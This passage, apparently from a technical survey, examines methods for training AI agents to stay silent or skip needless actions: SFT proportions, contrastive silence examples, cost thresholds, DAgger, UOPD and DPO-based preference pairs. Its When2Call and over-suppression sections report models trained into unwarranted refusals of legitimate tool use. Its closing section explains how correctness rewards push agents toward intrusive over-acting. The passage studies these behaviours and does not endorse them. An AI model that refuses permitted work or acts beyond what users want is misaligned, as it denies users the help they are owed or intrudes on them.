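Proportions may not fully explain the decline, though. Mendi and Bent attribute it to training sets with too much speech, but the version trained on the natural 13% also scored below the untrained model. The filter that removed its faulty reasoning from the training data may have contributed. The AUROC figures are also imprecise. The confidence interval for the balanced version runs from 0.58 to 0.74, which is consistent with a modest loss or gain. A second model, Nemotron-3-Nano, showed the same pattern. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.26 when 52% of its training examples called for speech.

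Mendi and Bent also trained the reasoning model with GRPO, but its macro-F1 went from 0.536 to 0.520 under one reward and 0.549 under another, changes within the variation between runs. This was partly because GRPO provides no training signal at a moment when every sampled response gets the same reward.

### Choosing which silences to show

Adding more examples in which the model should stay silent may not help if it can recognise them by a shortcut. An assistant that guides somebody through a recipe might learn that people usually finish a step after half a minute, and then speak once that time has passed, without learning what a finished step looks like.

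*Speak When You See It* shows that a rule based only on elapsed time can outscore published systems. In the two benchmarks it examines, QICD and Ego-MC-Bench, an assistant follows a cook through a head-mounted camera. Every five seconds, it must decide whether the current step is complete and, if not, whether the cook has made a mistake. An alarm during a mistake-free step spoils the score for that step, even if the assistant later confirms the step at the right time. On Ego-MC-Bench, a rule that raised an alarm after 25 seconds and confirmed the step after 30, without using the video, scored a mistake F1 of 0.373, compared with 0.27 for the best published system.

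That rule never confirmed a step in time, so its high score on mistakes doesn't make it a useful assistant. For a fairer comparison, the study tried thousands of blind rules, which could use the elapsed time, the text of the instruction and the usual length of each step, but not the video. It recorded the best mistake F1 these rules reached at each level of accuracy in confirming steps. None of the 18 published results on Ego-MC-Bench had a higher mistake F1 than the best blind rule at the same level of accuracy.

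The study's training method, Evidence-Contrastive Training, takes away the clock's advantage. It pairs a moment that calls for speech with a moment from another step of the same recording, at the same elapsed time, where the right answer is "no". There are two kinds of added example:

- A "notdone" example answers the question about completion. If one step is complete after 40 seconds, the example shows a different step after 40 seconds that still has at least 20 seconds to run.
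- A "clean" example answers the question about mistakes. It matches a moment when the cook has made a mistake with the same moment in a step that is going well and has at least 15 seconds left.

Both examples in a pair have the same kitchen, cook and elapsed time, so a model can't infer the answer from any of these, though the instruction can still differ. The training set had 4,068 notdone examples and 1,159 clean ones. The model was Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model that accepts video.

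On QICD, fine-tuning without these pairs led to false alarms in 48% of the mistake-free steps, and including both kinds of pair reduced this to 26%. Giving more weight to the silent examples already in the data reduced it only to 40%, so the choice of silent examples mattered more than their number. Matching the examples exactly in time mattered less, since null-action examples from random moments of the same steps reduced the rate to 31%.

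Using more clean examples also greatly reduced false alarms. With the standard amount, false alarms spoiled an average of 26% of the mistake-free steps across four training runs. With three times that amount, they spoiled 9.2% in a single run. A single run with three-quarters of the standard amount had a rate of 22.3%, which is better than the standard average despite fewer clean examples, so chance differences between runs can account for several points. The fall to 9.2% is probably too large to be due to chance.

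A set of 931 test pairs, built in the same way as the training pairs, checked whether the model had learned to use the video. A policy that uses only elapsed time scores 0.50 on them. On pairs about mistakes, the model scored 0.65 without the added examples and 0.76 with them. On pairs about completion, every fine-tuned version scored between 0.87 and 0.92, so ordinary SFT had already taught the model to recognise a finished step. Replacing each video with another recording, of the same recipe where possible, reduced accuracy in confirming steps from 41.2% to 13.4%.

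All four training runs also beat the blind frontier on both benchmarks, clearly on Ego-MC-Bench (by 0.17 to 0.28 in mistake F1) but narrowly on QICD (by 0.01 to 0.06). In some runs, the QICD margin disappeared when the blind rules could also use the lengths of the earlier steps in the recording.

The added silences reduced false alarms, but they also made the assistant miss more mistakes. The share of mistakes it caught fell from about 45% to 25% on QICD, and from 35% to 18% on Ego-MC-Bench. The share of its alarms that were scored as correct (precision) rose from 18% to 25% on QICD, but the scoring gives credit for any alarm at the right time, whatever it is about. In a manual check of 25 credited alarms, 9 named the mistake that the annotators had marked, 3 named part of it and 13 named a different one.

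### Setting the threshold from costs

A developer can also leave the examples unchanged and control when the agent uses what it has learned. In *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates at each step the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer of help. Both estimates should be calibrated, which means, for example, that users accept about 70% of the offers given an acceptance probability of 0.7.

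The agent makes an offer only if

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN),

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of missing a chance to help. One way to reach this rule is to compare two expected costs. An offer goes wrong when the user rejects it, so its expected cost is (1 − p_accept) × C_FA. Silence goes wrong when the user needed help and would have accepted it, which costs p_need × p_accept × C_FN if the two probabilities multiply. The offer is worth making when its expected cost is no higher. If the need is certain, the rule becomes the ordinary cost threshold.

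Suppose a missed chance is three times as bad as a false alarm. The agent then speaks when p_accept is at least 0.27 if p_need is 0.9, or at least 0.77 if p_need is 0.1. It thinks for longer only when its first estimate is close to the threshold, since extra reasoning is unlikely to change the decision in a clear case.

Imitation comes in when the developer wants a smaller model to do this. A teacher, DeepSeek-R1, runs the whole procedure on recorded activity in coding, writing and daily life. Fu and colleagues rank its decisions by

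R = y_accept − (q_need − y_need)² − 1{help predicted} × (q_accept − y_accept)²,

where each q is the teacher's probability and each y is the right answer, 0 or 1. The last term applies only when the teacher predicted a need for help. They kept the 1,800 best-ranked examples, less than a third of the training set, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. The threshold stays outside the student, so a developer can change the costs without training it again.

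On ProactiveBench, a test of unprompted assistance, the student had a false-alarm rate of 22.94% and an F1 of 86.61%, compared with 50.22% and 66.47% for Qwen2-7B-Proactive, the earlier system built for this benchmark. The student also did better than its teacher, whose false-alarm rate was 27.64%, and human evaluators confirmed this.

These results are much weaker evidence of restraint than they look. "False-alarm rate" here means the share of the agent's offers that were unwanted (one minus precision), not the false-action rate. Qwen3-8B already had a false-alarm rate of 26.67% before training, so the comparison with an older model exaggerates the effect of training. The larger change was in recall, which rose from 73.79% to 98.88% as the student learned to make more offers.

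The student trained with PRISM may hardly have stayed silent. If each of the 233 test clips counts as one decision, the published percentages fit 178 accepted offers, 53 unwanted offers, two missed chances and no correct silences, which would make the false-action rate 100%. The same arithmetic gives roughly 40% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. The share of clips counted as calling for help also differs between systems, which suggests that the judges rated each system's own offers. On this reading, PRISM usefully taught the student to make offers that people accept, but did not teach it to hold back.

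The ranking formula may have contributed to this. If acceptance counts as 0 when the agent makes no offer, staying silent scores 0 even when it is the right choice, while an accepted offer can score up to 1. Keeping only the top-ranked examples would then remove silences first.

A cost-derived threshold also needs well-calibrated probabilities. When Fu and colleagues tested thresholds without the rest of the system, a fixed threshold of 0.5 had an F1 of 80.74%, compared with 70.29% for the threshold that adjusts to p_need and 46.83% for one based on the costs alone. They attribute this to poorly calibrated estimates of need. Although the theory of costs is sound, a developer who applies it to bad estimates can get worse results than one who uses a fixed threshold.

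### Labels for situations the student reaches

Better-chosen examples from a teacher's own behaviour still leave out situations that only the student's mistakes create, such as the moment after a needless remark. Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), a method from 2011, gets labels for them by letting the student act. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapt it to agents that work over many turns:

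1. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability β, and the student acts otherwise.
2. Whoever acts, the teacher also marks the action that it would have taken there.
3. The student trains on these labels with the ordinary SFT loss.
4. The process repeats with a smaller β, so that the student's own behaviour increasingly decides which situations come up.

Letting the teacher take some of the turns early on keeps a weak student from failing at once and filling the data with hopeless situations. In theory, DAgger's advantage over plain imitation grows with the length of the task, because its worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of steps, while that of plain imitation grows with the square. For an agent that errs 2% of the time over 50 steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound is about one wrong step with DAgger and about 50, or every step, with plain imitation.

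Li and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs. They compared it with SFT on the teacher's successful runs and with on-policy distillation, in which the student takes every action and the teacher scores the student's choices by the probability the teacher assigns to them.

| Student | Untrained | SFT | On-policy distillation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
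| Qwen3-4B | 11.2% | 22.9% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.7% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 29.8% |

The figures are shares of faults fixed. Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's choices were from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With plain SFT, the distance fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This fits the explanation that plain SFT doesn't cover situations the student creates.

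Fixing software nearly always calls for another action, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about training agents to stay silent. The method should also work for that if the teacher's labels include null actions, because the labels could then show that the agent should do nothing further after an unwanted remark or a needless tool call.

### When copying the right action beats penalising the wrong one

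When the student reaches a new situation, we can train it to copy the action the teacher would take, or adjust the student's own actions by comparing the probabilities that the student and teacher give them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *UOPD* that copying can help in a case where the comparison does harm.

On-policy distillation uses the comparison. It minimises the reverse KL divergence,

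KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_i log(p_i / u_i),

where p_i is the student's probability of action i and u_i the teacher's. SFT on the teacher's actions minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(teacher ‖ student), apart from a constant. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they can push the student in different directions on the way there.

The proof uses one decision with three actions. Actions a and b succeed and earn a reward of 1, while action c fails and earns 0. In an invented example, a might be silence, b a harmless "thanks" and c an interruption that derails the meeting. The student starts by giving each action a probability of one third. The teacher succeeds 80% of the time, almost always by choosing a. The table shows the result of one small training step (step size 0.1) with each method.

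| Action | Reward | Student before | Teacher | After reverse KL | After copying the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: silence | 1 | 0.333 | 0.792 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| b: "thanks" | 1 | 0.333 | 0.008 | 0.305 | 0.322 |
| c: interruption | 0 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.329 |
| Chance of success | | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.660 | 0.671 |

The reverse-KL step makes the interruption more likely, even though the student already interrupts 1.7 times as often as the teacher. The update depends on how each action's log ratio, log(p_i / u_i), compares with the average. The student says "thanks" 42 times as often as the teacher, so the interruption's log ratio is below average, and the interruption gains some of the probability that "thanks" loses. Copying the teacher makes the interruption less likely, because that update depends on the difference p_i − u_i, which is positive for the interruption.

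The proposition shows only that such cases exist. From this starting point, with a teacher that succeeds 80% of the time, the reverse-KL step does harm only if the teacher gives b a probability below about 5%. With further training, both methods can reach the teacher's behaviour. Still, the example shows an advantage of imitation that matters for restraint, because a label determines what the agent will do instead of an unwanted action, which lowering that action's probability doesn't do.

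Zhang and colleagues combine the two methods. The teacher assigns a probability to each action the student proposes. If the probability is unusually low, the teacher's own action replaces the student's, and the student learns to copy it. Otherwise, the student carries out its own action and learns from the reverse-KL comparison. In one schedule, the teacher replaced about 30% of actions at first and 5% later.

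A preliminary experiment supports having the teacher intervene where it finds the student's action implausible. An untrained student succeeded at 13 of 93 household tasks in a text-based simulator. The student succeeded at 24 when the teacher replaced one action it found implausible, and at 15 when the teacher replaced one randomly chosen action. In the full method, leaving out the copying loss reduced success on unfamiliar household tasks from 88.8% to 80.8%.

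None of the tasks tested whether the agent could leave a person alone, but the search experiment comes closest to the problem of unwanted actions. A student trained with UOPD answered questions by searching an encyclopedia. On four sets of questions, it was 2.67 to 8 percentage points more accurate than with plain on-policy distillation. It also took 3.90 turns on average, down from 5.19. Most turns before the final answer are searches, so the student probably learned to skip some needless ones.

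### Who labels the silences

All these methods need a person or a model to mark when the agent should do nothing. In the *When2Speak* data, GPT-4-turbo wrote the conversations and decided where the assistant would speak. Nama and colleagues based each conversation on a question from Yahoo Answers and included the best answer in the prompt, so GPT-4-turbo had information that the trained model would not have. They also told it to have the assistant appear one to three times in at least 20 exchanges. The 13% share of speech therefore reflects that instruction, not how often real groups want help.

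A developer has to measure the proportions with real users before matching them in the training data. If a real group wanted a remark at only 3% of moments, a model trained on the "natural" 13% would speak whenever the true probability that a remark was wanted was above about 17%, so it would again be too talkative. The test conversations came from the same generator as the training ones, so the fine-tuned models may have learned some of its habits along with good timing.

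A stronger model is not an obvious replacement. Mendi and Bent gave the same task to two older OpenAI models without training them on it. GPT-4o missed every moment that the labels marked for speech. GPT-5.1 spoke at 47.3% of the moments marked for silence, and at 73.2% when it reasoned first. The experiment doesn't show whether these models judge timing badly or the labels are partly arbitrary. DAgger would increase a poor teacher's influence, because the teacher labels every situation that the student reaches. If the teacher stepped in as readily as the tutoring models that Teo and colleagues tested, the student would mostly learn to intervene.

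Human labels have gaps as well. In the cooking data, a null-action example about mistakes comes from a step where annotators marked no mistake. If they overlooked one, the model learns to ignore it.

Users' reactions could supply labels, but mostly for the agent's actions. A user who dismisses an offer shows that it was unwanted, but users usually don't react when the agent stays silent, whether they welcomed the silence or were stuck. Fu and colleagues partly correct for this by giving more weight to reactions at moments when the agent rarely speaks. If it speaks at one such moment in 20, each reaction counts 20 times. The correction doesn't cover moments when the agent never speaks. For those, a developer still has to rely on somebody's judgement or let the agent interrupt a few people to find out.

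## The case for preference pairs

SFT trains an agent on examples of what to do, and a preference pair adds an example of what to avoid. People who train with pairs expect an agent to learn restraint better from good examples paired with its own mistakes than from good examples alone.

Training on good examples alone sometimes fails to teach a model to hold back. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports a test in which models were fine-tuned on 900 examples. Each example showed a direct answer if the model could answer the question unaided, and otherwise a tool call and what followed. The training made the models more accurate, but Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B called tools slightly more often. Using a classifier's predictions directly to decide when a tool was needed cut calls by 21% to 38%. The training set was small, so more examples might have helped.

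### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an older method with two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward without moving the language model too far from where it began. The second stage maximises

E[r(h, y)] − β KL(π(· | h) ‖ π_ref(· | h)),

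where r(h, y) is the reward for response y after history h, π_ref is the frozen reference model and β is the price of moving away from it. The best policy is

π(y | h) = π_ref(y | h) × exp(r(h, y)/β) / Z(h),

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A small β makes the factor steeper. At β = 0.1, a response that earns 0.1 more reward than another becomes 2.7 times as probable relative to it.

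Z(h) is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the equation for the reward:

r(h, y) = β log[π(y | h) / π_ref(y | h)] + β log Z(h).

They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a rater prefers the chosen response y⁺ to the rejected response y⁻ with probability σ(r(h, y⁺) − r(h, y⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Both responses follow the same history, so Z(h) cancels in the subtraction. What remains depends only on the margin

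m = log[π(y⁺ | h) / π_ref(y⁺ | h)] − log[π(y⁻ | h) / π_ref(y⁻ | h)],

which measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The DPO loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(βm),

and its gradient is

∇L = −β × σ(−βm) × [∇log π(y⁺ | h) − ∇log π(y⁻ | h)].

Training moves against the gradient, and each factor has its own job:

- The bracket sets the direction. Its first term raises the log-probability of the chosen response, as SFT would, and its second term lowers that of the rejected response.
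- σ(−βm) is the pair's weight. It equals the probability, according to the reward implied by the current model, that a rater would have picked the rejected response. It starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the model moves the wrong way and falls towards 0 as the margin grows.
- β scales the step and also controls how quickly the weight falls.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate. They also found evidence that rejected responses carry useful information. Fine-tuning a model on only the chosen summaries of Reddit posts did not improve it significantly, but GPT-4 preferred the DPO-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time.

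### A decision between two actions

Suppose an agent can only speak or stay silent, and at some moment the reference model speaks with probability 0.8. In every preference pair for this moment, silence is the chosen response. In SFT on silence, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of speaking is p, the current probability of speaking. In DPO, it is β times the pair's weight. The table shows both gradients as p falls, with β = 0.1.

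| Probability of speaking | Shift in log-odds | DPO weight | DPO gradient | SFT gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.047 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.77 | 0.43 | 0.043 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.98 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.01 |

The developer sets the step size separately for each method, so the last two columns should be compared by how fast they shrink. By the time the agent speaks with probability 0.2, the SFT gradient has fallen by three quarters, while the DPO weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43. The DPO weight stays high because a shift of 2.77 produces a reward gap of only 0.28 at this β. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with that gap would choose silence 57% of the time, but silence is the preferred response in every pair in the data.

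DPO also treats divided labels differently from SFT. If 60% of the pairs at indistinguishable moments prefer silence and 40% prefer speech, the loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.6, with m measured towards silence. At β = 0.1 this requires a shift of 4.05, which lowers the probability of speaking from 0.8 to 0.065. At β = 0.5 the same pairs would lower it only to 0.64. SFT on the same labels would bring it to 0.4. Under greedy decoding, the SFT agent and the DPO agent with β = 0.1 would always stay silent, while the DPO agent with β = 0.5 would always speak, so the choice of β can decide the agent's behaviour.

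None of this gives preference pairs an advantage in principle. When the only possible outputs are silence and the unwanted action, SFT on silence also makes the unwanted action less likely. Chen and Yuille (2026) prove a similar result for any number of actions in *Agentic-DPO*. If the chosen action comes from an expert and the rejected one is a random sample from the reference model, the average DPO gradient at the start of training points in the same direction as the SFT gradient and is β/2 times as large.

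The advantage of pairs must therefore come from somewhere else. It could come from developers choosing which moments and mistakes to include, or from outputs being long enough that making one response more likely doesn't reliably make a particular alternative less likely.

### Building a pair that teaches restraint

To make a pair for the message about the conference hall, the developer runs the agent up to that message and samples its next action. If the agent interrupts with a correction and the annotators judge that it should have waited, the interruption becomes the rejected response and the null action becomes the chosen one. Both responses follow the same conversation, so they differ only in the agent's decision to interrupt or wait.

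The rejected action should be one the model is likely to take. DPO measures its margin against the reference model, so a mistake the model makes one time in a thousand gets the same starting weight, 0.5, as one it makes constantly. Training on the rare mistake therefore changes the model with little effect on what users see.

Pairing actions from the same moment is harder in long tasks. Comparing a successful run with a failed one treats every step of the failed run as bad, including sensible steps before the mistake. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training agents with reinforcement learning and related methods, recommends pairing single steps instead. A checker passes or fails each step of a web agent's attempts. For example, it fails a step that sets a priority field to "Low" when the goal was "High". Each pair then combines a passing action and a failing one from different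 attempts that reached the same page in the same state. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* instead pairs entire runs from the same prompt, preferring runs with at most one tool call to runs with many. Such pairs show that fewer calls were better, but not which calls were unnecessary.

*Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) creates both halves of each preference pair from the same task. Its agents can load "skills", which are stored instructions or sequences of actions for a kind of task. The method, SelSkill, copies the task at a point where the agent is uncertain, forces the agent to use the skill in one copy and skip it in the other, and runs both to the end. A successful run is preferred to a failed one. If both succeed, the shorter run is preferred, so a redundant skill call becomes a rejected example even though it did no harm. If both fail, the pair is dropped. The loss counts only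 the first few turns after the two runs split, where the effect of the decision is clearest.

The method needs a task that can be rerun, and a group conversation cannot be. In the same study, access to skills improved the outcome in about 14% of paired runs, worsened it in 8% and made no clear difference in 78%.

An unwanted response can also be edited into a good one. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) describes an early use of DPO to suppress a behaviour. A chatbot for British universities, for example, might have instructions not to discuss American ones. A language model wrote conversations in which the chatbot broke such a rule, then criticised and rewrote the last reply. The rewritten reply was the chosen response and the original was the rejected one.

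Before training, their 13-billion-parameter model mentioned the forbidden topic in 34% of test replies, whether or not it had been told to avoid it. After DPO on these pairs with β = 0.5, the model mentioned it in 15% of replies when told to avoid it and still in 34% without that instruction. DPO therefore made the suppression depend on the instruction. Castricato and colleagues did not compare DPO with SFT because they thought the conversations were unsuitable for imitation. The chatbot always replied, so it learned to avoid a subject but not to stay silent.

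### Pairs in which acting is right

If every chosen response is the null action, an agent can satisfy all the pairs by acting less in every situation. This is over-suppression, in which the agent stops taking needed actions as well as unwanted ones.

Suppose training adds the same amount b to the log-odds of silence at every moment. As b grows, the loss falls on pairs in which silence is chosen, where it is −log σ(βb), and rises on pairs in which speech is chosen, where it is −log σ(−βb). With equal numbers of both, the best value of b is zero, so the model can lower the loss only by distinguishing between the moments. With three silent pairs for every speaking one, the best value of b is (log 3)/β, or about 11 at β = 0.1, which would reduce a probability of speaking of 0.8 to less than one in ten thousand. Training usually stops long before the shift gets that large, but the loss favours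 a shift towards silence from the first step.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a study of invented tool calls, therefore builds two kinds of preference pair. One favours an honest refusal over a fabricated call when the necessary tool is missing, and the other favours a correct call over a needless refusal when the tool is available.

SelSkill's forks do this without a quota, since either branch can be preferred. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator where skills had been a distraction, training reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's skill calls from 2.55 to 0.44 per task. Its success rate was 10.9 percentage points higher than that of the same model given skills without this training, and 7.8 points higher than that of a model without skills. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use where skills were useful, the same training method increased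 calls from 0.73 to 1.01 per task, and success rose from 18.5% to 24.2%.

Preference pairs that contrast using a skill with skipping it do not guarantee restraint. When Chen and colleagues trained the ALFWorld agent only on such pairs, built at the points where it had actually called a skill, and left out pairs of successful and failed runs, it made 4.29 calls per task, more than before training. Only 41.7% of those calls ran without error.

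### Long responses and third options

A tool call or a spoken remark is a long sequence of tokens with many possible near-copies. SFT on a correct tool call also tends to raise the probability of similar wrong ones, because they begin with the same tokens. A preference pair can target the difference between the correct call and a wrong one. If the chosen and rejected calls are identical up to a date, the tokens before the date contribute equally to both halves of the margin and cancel, so the comparison trains the model on the date and what follows.

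The same property has a drawback. Because the DPO loss depends only on the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, it can be zero even when a third response is more probable than either. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which the chosen response has a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0 and a third one 0.8. The DPO loss is zero because the chosen response is infinitely more probable than the rejected one, but the SFT loss reaches zero only when the chosen response has a probability of 1.

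In the group chat, the third response might be an unnecessary "Noted!" DPO could remove the hasty correction and still leave the agent talking 80% of the time. Developers can reduce this risk by adding a loss term that raises the absolute probability of the chosen response (a likelihood anchor) or by mixing ordinary SFT examples back into the training (supervised replay).

### When2Call: four ways to respond

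The most detailed comparison between imitation and pairs for withholding tool calls comes from *When2Call*. Each question in it has four possible responses:

- answer directly;
- call a tool;
- ask a follow-up question;
- say that the available tools can't answer the question.

Every question requires a tool, for example to look up live data, so any direct answer is made up. If a tool fits and the user has supplied the necessary details, the model should call it. If a detail is missing, the model should ask for it, and if no tool fits, it should say so.

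A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, produced most of the data from existing tool-calling questions. It left some questions unchanged, rewrote others to omit a required detail, and wrote new ones that were close to the tool's subject but beyond the tool's abilities, such as a question about grades for a student-records tool that can't look them up. The model also wrote the wrong responses to each question, which makes preference pairs easy to build. Each pair has the correct response as the chosen one and one of the three wrong responses, picked at random, as the rejected one.

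The training set combines these pairs with an equal number in which both responses are tool calls, to preserve the model's ability to use tools. In the added pairs, the chosen response is correct, and the rejected one lacks a required detail, contains a wrong value or omits one of several necessary calls.

The study trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in three ways. The baseline was trained with SFT on existing tool-calling data, and the second version with SFT on a blend that included the *When2Call* examples. The third was the baseline trained further on the preference pairs with reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a relative of DPO, using a penalty strength of 0.05. The table gives results for the larger model. The first four rows are calculated from the published counts of its multiple-choice answers, and the last three are scores reported in the study.

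| | Baseline SFT | SFT with *When2Call* | Baseline, then pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a tool when no call was right | 54.1% | 24.0% | 15.5% |
| … because a detail was missing | 69.5% | 26.7% | 24.4% |
| … because no tool fitted | 41.5% | 21.8% | 8.2% |
| Called a tool when a call was right | 97.4% | 88.3% | 76.6% |
| Chose a tool call with no tools provided | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Held back from irrelevant tools on BFCL | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |
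| Wrote a correct call on BFCL | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |

The study concludes that preference training better balances avoiding wrong calls with making correct ones. SFT on the new examples made the model too cautious and reduced its ability to write correct calls by 4.7 points on BFCL, while training on pairs kept that ability and reduced wrong calls further. On the 4-billion-parameter model, training on pairs also did better than SFT on the new examples (54.0% against 51.7%), though both were below the baseline's 57.9%.

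The multiple-choice results are less favourable to preference pairs. Compared with SFT on the new examples, training on pairs reduced the false-action rate by 8.5 percentage points but raised the missed-action rate by 11.7. For 1,000 questions, half of which call for a tool, that means 43 fewer wrong calls and 58 more missed ones. Pairs would be the better choice only for a developer who considers a wrong call at least 1.4 times as bad as a missed one.

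Most of the lost calls became refusals. Of the 1,295 questions for which a suitable tool was available, the SFT model said it could not answer 9, and the preference-trained model 138. Of the 1,062 questions for which the model should have asked for a missing detail, the SFT model refused 14 and the preference-trained model 107. Preference training therefore reduced one kind of unwanted response partly by increasing unwarranted refusals.

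The extra tool-call pairs may explain why the two tests disagree. Both responses in these pairs call a tool, so the decision to call one cancels out of the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. The pairs can teach the model to fill in the details of a call correctly, which improves BFCL scores, but they do little to preserve its willingness to call a tool at all. Pairs in which a correct call is chosen over a refusal would help preserve it. The set contains some of these, but the rejected response is selected at random, so it is only sometimes a refusal.

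The preference-trained model's lead in macro-F1 also depended on the test format. It was 3 points on multiple-choice questions but grew to 9 (66.1 against 57.1) when GPT-4-Turbo sorted 300 freely written answers into the four categories. The multiple-choice scores are less reliable because the models had seen stock phrasings of the non-tool answers in training.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of rejected responses, because the preference-trained model also had an extra training stage and a different mix of examples. Since every question requires a tool, the test doesn't measure needless calls to a suitable tool.

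### Agentic-DPO: learning from one's own next mistake

Chen and Yuille's method gets its rejected actions from the model that it is training. It starts with recordings of an expert completing tasks, which SFT would simply imitate. After a first stage of SFT, the method works as follows:

1. At each recorded step, the student proposes four possible next actions. None is carried out.
2. The method discards proposals that it can't parse and those that amount to the expert's action.
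3. The most probable remaining proposal becomes the rejected action, and the expert's action is the chosen one. If no proposal remains, the step is skipped.
4. The student trains on these pairs with the DPO loss and a likelihood anchor.
5. The process repeats, up to five times, so that the rejected actions keep up with the student's current mistakes.

Chen and Yuille also write each action in several formats, for example by changing the tool names, so that the model learns the decision rather than its wording. This augmentation can improve plain SFT too, so the fair comparison is with SFT that also uses it. The table gives success rates on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, and on the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers over many turns.

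| Student | Test | SFT | SFT with varied formats | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | StableToolBench | 57.1% | 83.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | τ-bench | 18.0% | 22.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | StableToolBench | 65.2% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | τ-bench | 20.4% | 26.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | StableToolBench | 78.5% | 92.2% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | τ-bench | 21.7% | 23.8% | 41.4% |

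On StableToolBench, varied formats alone account for most of the gain over SFT. On τ-bench they help little, and most of the gain comes from training on preference pairs. The 9-billion-parameter model matched one trained with GRPO (40.0%), and each training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. Training this model to prefer whole successful runs to failed ones was much less reliable, averaging 20.9% on τ-bench with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between training runs. This supports pairing single steps.

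The method also did better than SFT on tools outside its training data. After training with it on a public tool-calling dataset, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 57.18 on BFCL's "live" questions, compared with 56.11 for the untrained model and 51.54 after SFT.

It is less clear that the rejected actions produced these gains. Training on pairs without the likelihood anchor did worse than SFT with varied formats. On StableToolBench, the smallest student scored 72.5% against 83.4%, and a second small model, Gemma3-4B, scored 62.5% against 72.4%. Without the first stage of SFT, both models scored zero, because they stopped producing actions that the software could read.

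Most of the learning may even come from the anchor. Chen and Yuille set β to 0.008 and the strength of the anchor to 0.5. Their result for randomly sampled mistakes implies that, at the start of training, the DPO term contributes 0.004 times the SFT gradient and the anchor contributes 0.5 times, so more than 99% of the first update is imitation. The DPO term matters more later, because its weight hardly falls while the SFT gradient shrinks. In a two-action decision, the two terms would contribute equally only when the wrong action's probability had fallen to about 0.8%. These proportions are rough, because real actions consist of many tokens.

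The pairs may help mainly by selecting which steps to train on. The method skips every step at which the student already agrees with the expert, so the anchor applies only where they differ. If this explains the benefit, SFT on those same steps could achieve much of the gain. No published ablation tests this by keeping the selected steps and the anchor while removing only the rejected actions. A variant of SFT that reweights its examples did reach 33.0% on τ-bench with the 9-billion model, about halfway between ordinary SFT with varied formats and Agentic-DPO.

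The evidence that this method teaches restraint is indirect. At each τ-bench step the agent either calls a tool or replies to the customer, so some of the rejected actions must be needless tool calls, but Chen and Yuille report only overall success. Like plain imitation, the method also leaves out the situations that follow from the student's own mistakes, because all its pairs come from the expert's recordings.

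## The case for changing the reward: how scoring correctness can favour intrusive agents

Labels and preference pairs show an agent the right response at a given moment. Reinforcement learning teaches it whatever earns the most reward, so an agent that constantly interrupts may have learned exactly what it was rewarded for. Researchers who take this view want to change the reward, because later training that rewards interruptions could undo the effect of better examples.

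### What a correctness reward pays for

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* sets out the argument for tool calls. Let R be the reward for a correct final answer, C(a) the cost of action a (in time or money, for example) and λ the weight that the reward gives to this cost. The agent's payoff is

U = R × 1{answer correct} − λ × C(a).

Let P_act and P_null be the chances of a correct answer with the action and with the null action. Acting has the higher average payoff when

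P_act − P_null > (λ/R) × (C_act − C_null).

A correctness reward sets λ to zero, so the condition becomes P_act − P_null > 0. A search that raises the chance of a right answer from 95% to 95.01% is then worth making, however slow or expensive it is. If the search doesn't change that chance, searching and not searching earn the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to drop the search. Likewise, an assistant rewarded whenever a group books the right date loses nothing by interrupting people who would have noticed a mistake themselves.

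A reward for the final outcome discourages actions that make the outcome worse. Using tools often has this effect on easy problems. When models could use a tool on grade-school maths problems that they usually solved alone, their accuracy fell by an average of 3.3 to 14.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. This reward should therefore lead to too many actions where acting helps slightly or makes no difference, but not where it does harm.

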